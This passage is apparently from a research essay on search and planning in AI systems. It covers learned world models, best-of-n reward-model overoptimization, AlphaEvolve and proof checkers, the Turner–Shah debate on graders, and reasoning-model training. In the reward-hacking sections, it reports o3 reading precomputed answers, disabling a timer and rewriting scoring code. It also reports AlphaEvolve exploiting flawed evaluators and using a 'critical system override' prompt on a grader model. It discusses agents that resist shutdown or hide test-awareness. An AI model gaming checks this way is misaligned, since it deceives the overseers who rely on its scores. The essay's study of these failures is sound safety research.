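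Byrnes concludes that the plan will fail, and that it would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die and cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits it. A fitness agent could get more reward by forcing its user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce or manipulate the user into reporting it. Adjusting the reward function over time doesn't help if every possible version is dangerous. Developers currently fix such problems by switching the agent off and changing something, but a good enough planner would plan ways around this too.

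In an interview Byrnes quotes, Silver said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would change course when it noticed people's distress. Silver didn't claim to have the full answer and called for much more research. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write a reward function that gives an agent that goal, but thinks one probably exists, since human brains somehow produce real kindness. The argument is strongest against rewards that can be measured and gamed, like step counts. How far it applies depends on how capable the planner is, and the systems in this section are nowhere near capable enough to plan around their developers.

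### LeCun's planners with fixed costs

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also proposed that future AI should plan with a learned world model, but wanted engineers to write part of the objective and freeze it. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presented this design as a route to systems that can reason and plan yet remain "steerable and safe". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that a cost module would compute a single number, the agent's level of discomfort, which the agent would try to keep low over time. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the agent and violations of behavioural rules. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost.

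LeCun's case rests on the intrinsic cost, which is frozen. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest cost, so whoever designs the intrinsic cost determines how the agent behaves. Freezing it is meant to keep the agent's aims from drifting as it learns. The intrinsic cost could penalize entering dangerous places, handling dangerous tools, or seeing people in pain. It could also reward being around people and seeing their joy.

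Byrnes examines these passages in an earlier post, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One objection is that some of LeCun's other suggestions, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, would give an agent reasons to resist control. For example, an agent that needs to keep its battery charged has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it from recharging. Another objection is that no simple line of code can detect joy, so engineers would have to train a network to recognize it and then freeze that network. The planner would then search for whatever the frozen network rates most highly, which might be people on a permanent heroin drip who keep thanking the agent, or a film with strange textures that fool the network. The critic adds another learned estimate that can go wrong in new situations.

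Byrnes expects a defender to suggest removing the troublesome drives or treating the AI well. But the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would also give it reasons to seek power. Kind treatment makes people kind in return largely because they have social instincts, and an agent wouldn't have those unless someone worked out how to build them in.

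Freezing a cost function prevents anyone, including the agent, from changing it, but the agent can still find plans that score well for the wrong reasons. LeCun's design is most convincing where engineers can directly measure what they care about, such as the force a robot arm exerts near a person. A simple limit on force has no learned score to exploit, although the planner must still predict the force correctly. The more a cost function depends on recognizing something as complicated as joy, the more it resembles the learned scores that misled Chang's and Jia's planners.

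### How these planners do on the four tests

On the location test, an engineer can point to the networks that compute MuZero's score but can't read an objective in them. The running system has no equivalent of AlphaZero's few readable lines of code that determine who won. LeCun's planner would do better wherever its intrinsic cost is ordinary code. If part of that cost were a frozen network that recognizes joy, the network would be easy to find but no easier to read than MuZero's value function.

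MuZero would probably be harder to retarget than AlphaZero. An engineer who wanted it to hoard pawns could replace its reward and value predictions, but the hidden state might not track pawns accurately, because training only required it to record what helped predict the old reward, value and policy. Silver and Sutton's agent would also be hard to retarget, since after a change of reward function its plans would follow the old value function until it had learned a new one.

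The robot planners that aim for pictures do far better. When Liu and colleagues changed only the target, the same frozen network became much more competent. Some of that competence came from the recorded routes. Replaying the actions from the closest recording succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time, more often than the planner that had to find its own actions. When Liu and colleagues moved the starting positions slightly, replaying succeeded only 65.6 per cent of the time, while a planner that used the model to choose among eight recorded action sequences succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time.

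Whether these planners pass the search test depends on what counts as the objective. They pass almost automatically if it is the learned score, because a larger search finds plans with better scores. If it is the real reward or goal, they pass only where the learned score is accurate enough, as it was in pushing the T-shaped block but not in Metaworld. A planner can therefore become more target-like with respect to its learned score while getting worse at the task its designers set.

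The closest thing to a conflict test for MuZero comes from Hamrick and colleagues, who trained agents on one kind of maze in a simplified Ms. Pacman and tested them on another. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per action and then hurt badly. Planning with an exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on only a few mazes, but the scores of agents planning this way levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. Even with perfect predictions of what would happen next, the search still relied on a policy and value function learned from the training mazes.

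## Search scored by a grader or a program: best-of-n sampling and AlphaEvolve

MuZero and the robot planners must predict an action's results before scoring it. Search is simpler when a system can produce finished work and score that directly. A language model writes several candidates, an evaluator scores each one, and ordinary software keeps the best. *Best-of-n sampling* runs this loop once, with a learned network as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs it thousands of times, gives the language model the best candidates to improve on, and normally uses a program as the evaluator. Neither method changes the language model's weights, so its learned tendencies stay the same and all the steering comes from selection.

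### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling scores answers with a *reward model*. To train one, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and a network learns to give scores that predict their choices. Developers often use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling uses them at inference time instead. The language model writes *n* answers, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

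The usual measure of how far this moves a system from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new process makes an answer than the old one did. For best-of-n sampling it has an exact value. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which favours high values, so

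$$KL=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result doesn't depend on the reward model, so a perfect one and a broken one move the system equally far from the original model, though in different directions.

To find out what happens to the quality of the answers, one would need people to grade tens of thousands of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, selected answers with the small models, and measured the quality of those answers with the large one. The results fitted a simple formula,

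$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{KL}$$

where $R$ is the improvement over a single random answer. The constant $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gain. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, which are only illustrative values, the formula gives the following.

| Answers sampled | Divergence from the original model | True quality |
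|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at about 147 samples, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Quality then declines slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. With these constants, the chosen answer would not fall to the level of a random one until about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the decline when they tested it at up to 60,000.

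Random errors in the score can't explain the decline. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in quality, so choosing a higher-scoring answer still improves quality. For quality to fall, the errors must be unusually large among the answers that selection favours. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may rate any long answer highly, and a large enough sample will contain answers that are much too long.

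Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Gao and colleagues thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate its grader, and warned that the formula might fail for models that could.

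### How much selection a reward model can support

Researchers now study this as *inference-time reward hacking*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper proves that, for best-of-n sampling and a broad class of similar methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. A developer who looks for the best $n$ will therefore find at most one peak. The paper calls this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, which is misleading, because the theorem also allows quality to rise forever.

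They also suggest softer ways to select, such as choosing answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. The choice is nearly random when $\lambda$ is small and almost always the top-scoring answer when $\lambda$ is large. A developer who has true scores for some answers can then tune $\lambda$ or $n$ to the value where the true score of the chosen answers peaks.

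Another approach is to correct the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that under ordinary best-of-n sampling, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, rises and then falls as $n$ grows. The paper's method trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network fails to do so for a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model learned from, so the method lowers that answer's score. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as $n$ grew. Chang's robot planners benefited from the same pessimism about unfamiliar options, trusting only the lowest of ten learned values.

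Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the number of human comparisons, $M$. Let $K$ be the divergence that selection is allowed to use, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The average gain in quality is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

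The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. Even a grader that ranked those answers perfectly could only pick the best of the relevant ones, of which there are about $2pM$, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. For best-of-n sampling, $K$ is about $\ln n-1$, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Raising the ceiling by 41 per cent requires roughly squaring the number of relevant comparisons.

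The proof assumes the quality of each answer is independent of the others, but a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones, so the experiments are better evidence for the result. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, with much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in quality.

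### Evolving programs against a scoring program

AlphaEvolve scores candidates with code instead of a reward model. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper describes it as an evolutionary coding agent. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, the user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program. The user normally also writes the evaluator, which runs and scores candidate programs.

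In each round, the software picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt. The language model writes modified versions, the evaluator scores them, and the best go into a database for later rounds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the database preserves variety. It can keep several separate populations, or programs that differ in length or complexity, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the other programs.

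The approach comes from FunSearch, which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits with one of the first language-model-driven results on open problems. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most used a *search mode*, in which the evolving programs are themselves search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored by the best solution it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. In Hubinger's terms, this is an optimizer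 that produces other optimizers. The code of those other optimizers can be inspected, although Georgiev and colleagues found that it was often hard to interpret.

A typical problem is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve place 593 spheres around the centre and penalized every overlap. AlphaEvolve got the total penalty below about $10^{-20}$, small enough for known mathematical results to show that an exact arrangement of 593 spheres existed nearby.

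Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. More search improved the evaluator's scores. On a test problem about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with 2, but cost more in total.

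Some of AlphaEvolve's records lasted only a few months. On the problem of how far differences between whole numbers can outnumber their sums, AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 numbers that raised a bound from about 1.14 to 1.1584. Mathematicians working closer to the original hand-made constructions then raised it to 1.173050, and later to 1.173077. On a second problem, about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962, Boyer and Li reached 0.901564 with another method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system from outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

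### Flaws in the scoring program

Georgiev and colleagues often saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". On the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated an integral of it numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong, so it received an impossibly high score.

The clearest case concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of triangles for any given number of edges. The exact answer is a known curve, and Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. They asked it for 100 graphs, plotted each as a point with its share of edges on one axis and its share of triangles on the other, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines,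 and smaller was better.

But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no graph has. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made its area smaller than the true optimum. Georgiev and colleagues then replaced the straight lines with bounds guaranteed to hold between the points, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. They noticed the mistake because they knew the answer. On an open problem, an invalid score only slightly better than the record would be much harder to spot.

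Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes another case. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every corner would have four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. With a score that heavily penalized short sides, it found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four.

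Tao recommends exact arithmetic and worst-case assumptions wherever a measurement is uncertain. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor, the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. AlphaEvolve then found the best possible sofa and new shapes for a three-dimensional version.

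A score can also be correct but measure something other than what the researchers want to know. AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that slightly beat a known construction for primes near a billion. The mathematicians cared about what happens as the primes grow without limit, and after closer analysis they concluded that the advantage would disappear in that limit.

When the test included a language model, AlphaEvolve found ways to manipulate that model. In one logic puzzle, it wrote questions for a weaker model to answer. Readers of Tao's post pointed out that the question with a perfect score began with a "critical system override" announcement and an order to tell the truth.

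Writing a good evaluator therefore takes work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, and got better with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from its rules. It has no numerical tolerance that a search could exploit. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement of the theorem doesn't express what the mathematician meant.

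Georgiev and colleagues used Lean after the search was over. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. All three steps succeeded in three dimensions. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

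Lean's yes-or-no result would be a poor score for AlphaEvolve's search because it doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. When the problem was to make seven infinite cylinders touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than counting contacts. It makes sense to let the search optimize a score that gives partial credit, then apply a strict check that the search has never optimized against. Google did something similar with hardware. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, AlphaEvolve's proposed change to an arithmetic circuit had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly.

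### The child who values hard work

The polygon case is a small example of a problem that Turner and Garrett Baker described in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). They consider an AI made of an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which rates them. Suppose the developers want diamonds, and succeed in training the actor to want only high ratings. The actor now has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner and Baker consider such an actor aligned to the evaluations, not to diamonds.

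Their illustration is a mother whose child often gets into trouble at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard (the "evaluation-child") or about working hard itself (the "value-child"). Both children behave well at first. As the evaluation-child gets cleverer, it notices that its mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher marks to plans that involve him, so it spends more time near him and less on schoolwork. Eventually it works out that a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard would make its model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The value-child has no reason to look for such a sequence, because scribbling isn't hard work.

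Turner explains that the argument in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) is about what an agent wants, and that it doesn't oppose planning or using grades as reward during training. Someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best is planning, but isn't trying to get the highest possible rating. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

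Turner agreed that a grader can be impossible to fool if it gives a score of 1 to one exactly specified sequence of actions and 0 to everything else, but replied that searching with such a grader only returns a plan its designer already had. The hard part is getting a plan that nobody could have specified and that does what people wanted when carried out in the real world. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres meets part of this standard, since it is correct and nobody knew it beforehand. But it is a list of positions that doesn't act on anything, and a program can check it completely, which isn't true of a plan for getting diamonds.

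### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah accepted the warning about graders but did not agree that developers should therefore prefer the value-child. He pointed out that in nearly every promising proposal, information about what is good comes from people, and some process has to carry it into whatever selects the AI's plans. The mother may instil a slightly wrong value, such as doing difficult things, and her child may then sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who wants diamonds may mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, or may strengthen thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks and end up with an AI that fills the universe with quartz.

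Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. On the shard-style account, they are influences on decisions, and weakening one makes an agent behave a little differently in some situations. People love their mothers, for example, without there being one exactly correct way to do it. Shah replied that the concern was wrong values rather than weakened ones, because an agent trained into the wrong value will use all its planning ability to pursue it. Byrnes's argument about learned value functions supports Shah, because an agent with instilled values must still judge untried plans with something it learned from familiar ones.

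The commenter tailcalled gave an example in which the value-child makes a mistake on its own. It reads that surgery can treat distraction, asks a friend to operate on its brain, and dies. Turner conceded that the child could make this mistake, but said it wouldn't search for mistakes on purpose, as the evaluation-child would.

Best-of-n sampling shows that a system can suffer badly from a grader's errors without searching for them. The language model writes each answer without seeing any score, yet quality still falls once $n$ is large enough. AlphaEvolve is closer to the evaluation-child. It builds each round on the highest-scoring programs, so a program that benefits slightly from a flaw in the grader becomes the starting point for others that benefit more. Turner's distinction therefore matters for how quickly a search finds errors, but an agent that considers a great many plans is still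 exposed to those errors even if it isn't looking for them.

Shah also saw an advantage in a separate grader. Developers who train an AI to value diamonds have to know in advance that they want diamonds and not sapphires. A grader can give a high rating to a plan that first helps them decide, and they can change the grader later. A commenter who preferred instilled values agreed that this was the main benefit. An agent that works for a grader can therefore pass the retargeting test, whereas the value-child would need retraining. However, a separate grader is also something the agent can exploit.

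### What the language model still decides

Replacing the reward model redirects best-of-n sampling immediately, but only among answers that the language model was already likely to write. If the model writes an answer with probability $p$, the chance that the answer appears among $n$ samples is at most $np$. With 1,000 samples, an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, however highly the reward model would score it. AlphaEvolve can get past this limit because it builds on high-scoring programs from earlier rounds, so it can reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

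AlphaEvolve is also easier to retarget than any of the game players. Its objective is a short program, and a user can replace it, along with the problem description and starting program, without retraining anything. The language model's biases still strongly affect where the search goes. When a problem resembled one whose best solution is known to be a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, AlphaEvolve often guessed a Gaussian within a few rounds. Tao and colleagues had to disguise such problems to get it to try anything else.

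The strongest evidence comes from cases where the researchers changed the prompt but not the evaluator. One problem asks for the smallest set of points in a $q\times q$ grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about $q\log q$ of the grid's $q^2$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without saying how. For $q$ near 10,000, that means leaving out roughly eleven times as many points, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known result. The search could already reach these sets, but the model hadn't been proposing programs that led to them.

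A general hint wasn't enough on another problem, which was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 by itself, but it lowered the record to 2.6390 after Georgiev and colleagues gave it working code for a classical construction. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the particular problem wrote the prompt, and that it improved on the advice as much as it could while keeping its basic idea.

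Using a cheaper language model had mixed results. On an easy problem, a model that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output needed roughly twice as many calls, but it beat the published record for a few dollars. In the grid problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate sets. Runs that used only the strongest models were sometimes worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches. In analytic number theory, AlphaEvolve did poorly even with expert hints. Tao wasn't sure whether the prompts were at fault or whether such problems offer too few gradual improvements for this kind of search to follow.

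## Reasoning models: planning in written steps

AlphaEvolve runs its search in ordinary software and does not change the language model's weights. Developers of *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1, instead train the language model itself to carry out something like a search in the text it writes. Before answering, the model produces a long *chain of thought* in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another. Yet this training uses much the same kind of reinforcement learning that Turner had in mind when arguing that reward builds habits and does not install a goal.

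### Training on answers a program can check

Training starts from a language model that has already learned to predict human text. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and the model writes many attempts at each. An attempt earns a reward of, say, 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt changes the model's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

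$$(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word, $R$ is the attempt's reward and $b$ is the average reward on that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, $b$ is 0.25. The update then pushes up the probability of every word in the two successful attempts, with a weight of 0.75, and pushes down every word in the six failures, with a weight of 0.25.

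The checker evaluates only the answer, so when an answer passes, the update makes every step of the attempt more likely, including its false starts. If attempts that stop to check a result succeed more often, checking becomes more common. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released in September 2026, reports that the models learn through this training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The same update also reinforces attempts that succeeded by luck or by getting a wrong answer past the checker.

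This procedure is model-free because none of its components predicts the results of actions. It uses the formula of REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner names in the essay on reward.

### One policy for every part of the search

Suppose a system must find two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. A search program would go through the pairs, compute each product and stop at 91. A reasoning model might write that 10 times 10 is 100, which is too high, that moving the numbers apart lowers the product, and that 7 times 13 is 91. This is a loose form of search, but the work is divided differently than in systems with an engineered search.

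| Step | AlphaZero | AlphaEvolve | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose candidates | Policy network | Language model | Language model |
| Judge them | Value network and game rules | User's program | Language model |
| Decide what to explore next | Fixed formula | Selection software | Language model |
| Stop | Fixed budget | User | Language model, within a length limit |

AlphaZero may misjudge a position, but its code scores every line of play by the same method. A reasoning model doesn't have to judge its candidates by one standard, or judge them at all. It could wrongly write that 8 and 12 give 91 and stop. Its abandoned attempts also stay in the text and can influence what it writes next, whereas AlphaZero's search keeps a separate count and average for each move.

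### Ruthenis and Shah on retargeting

Rohin Shah had doubted Wentworth's proposal to find a network's internal search and give it a new goal, partly because search uses much more computation than heuristics and training selects hard for efficiency. After OpenAI's o-series appeared, the alignment writer Thane Ruthenis called this argument ironic in retrospect, since the whole field was now excited about using more computation at inference time. Shah stood by the argument, having long expected the first powerful AIs to be expensive to run. Shah replied that it was always obvious that a system could get better results by thinking longer, but that this is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would have such a goal.

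Ruthenis argued that the efficiency objection applies to "babble-and-prune", where a system generates many candidates and discards most of them, but not to the kind of search Wentworth meant, which works down from constraints. Ruthenis also expected the o-series to spend its computation on babble-and-prune, with a compact evaluator doing the pruning. The evaluator could be the model's own judgement of a target in the prompt, or an external theorem prover, and changing the evaluator would redirect the search.

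Shah agreed that changing the prompt or the evaluator would easily retarget near-future systems, and pointed out that this is true of any chatbot. If it stayed true up to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment was not a problem. Wentworth's proposal matters only if alignment is a problem, for instance because models learn to exploit mistakes in their supervision.

Ruthenis's description fits best-of-n sampling and AlphaEvolve well. It fits a single chain of thought less well, because the evaluator there is the model's own learned judgement, which nobody can replace separately. A new prompt changes what the model reads, but whether the model then judges its work by what the prompt asks for depends on its training, and the evidence on this is mixed.

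### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

One kind of evidence comes from running a model many times on the same question. If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, its wrong answers should be alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore split errors into a systematic part, the bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance. They define *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance, summed over questions $q_i$:

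$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i\text{error}(q_i)}$$

They mainly used a version based on KL divergence, but a version based on squared error gave similar results and is easier to work through. If a question has four options and A is correct, each answer can be written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance between each answer's list and the average list.

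| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky AI behaviour such as self-preservation. In every case, incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

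Harder questions get longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved results, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers.

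Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a quadratic function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

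RobertM, a LessWrong writer, disputes most of this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. RobertM argues that the small transformers were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about a capable system with the wrong aim. RobertM also rejects the argument that relies on optimizers being a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, but training finds them because it doesn't pick systems at random.

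RobertM's most damaging objection is to the definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost wholly incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue harmful goals. Similarly, the model in the last row of the table gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, yet 90 per cent of its error counts as incoherent. A model that cheated in one run out of ten, always in the same way, would get the same score.

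A reply on behalf of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still defended the approach, arguing that measured trends predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the link with longer tasks their most robust finding and the link with model intelligence inconsistent.

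Even the result about length has another possible explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can justify any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. The study is good evidence that long reasoning often goes wrong in different ways on different runs, but it doesn't rule out a goal that shows up only occasionally.

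### Scoring well in unintended ways

Evidence of an occasional goal comes from *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers or users didn't intend. Bondarenko and colleagues demonstrated it in reasoning models in 2025 using a small chess environment, and others have since measured it much more widely.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of o3 and other models by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the function the timer relied on. In another, o3 replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave a perfect score.

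An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder.

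After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions. It answered no every time, so ignorance doesn't explain the cheating. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated like this on the same tasks, although people were paid more for higher scores.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested for an effect of training, using eight settings in which a model can score well by doing the wrong thing. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating it, but can score better by leaving the link out for angry customers. In another, a model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.

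Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran these settings on four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reasoning training. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Across the pairs, exploitation rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The researchers note that much of the training used coding problems. They couldn't determine whether the models learned particular exploits in training or whether this style of reasoning makes exploits more likely in general.

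More recent models cheat less on some tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face that involved an internal OpenAI model.

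The significance of the zero is disputed. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that real improvement would have required OpenAI to fix serious reward hacking quickly, and that Astra may instead recognize tests and omit this from its written reasoning. This argument is speculative, but the system card was later amended to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

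### Where thoughts about reward come from

Turner's 2022 essay argues that a network starting from random weights has no particular reason to think about reward. Suppose an agent early in training puts trash away in a blue room. It has no more reason to think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it" than to think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", so neither thought is there for training to strengthen.

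A language model differs because *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text, has already given it thoughts about reward. Turner conceded this in a 2025 note and left open the empirical question of whether reinforcement then strengthens those thoughts.

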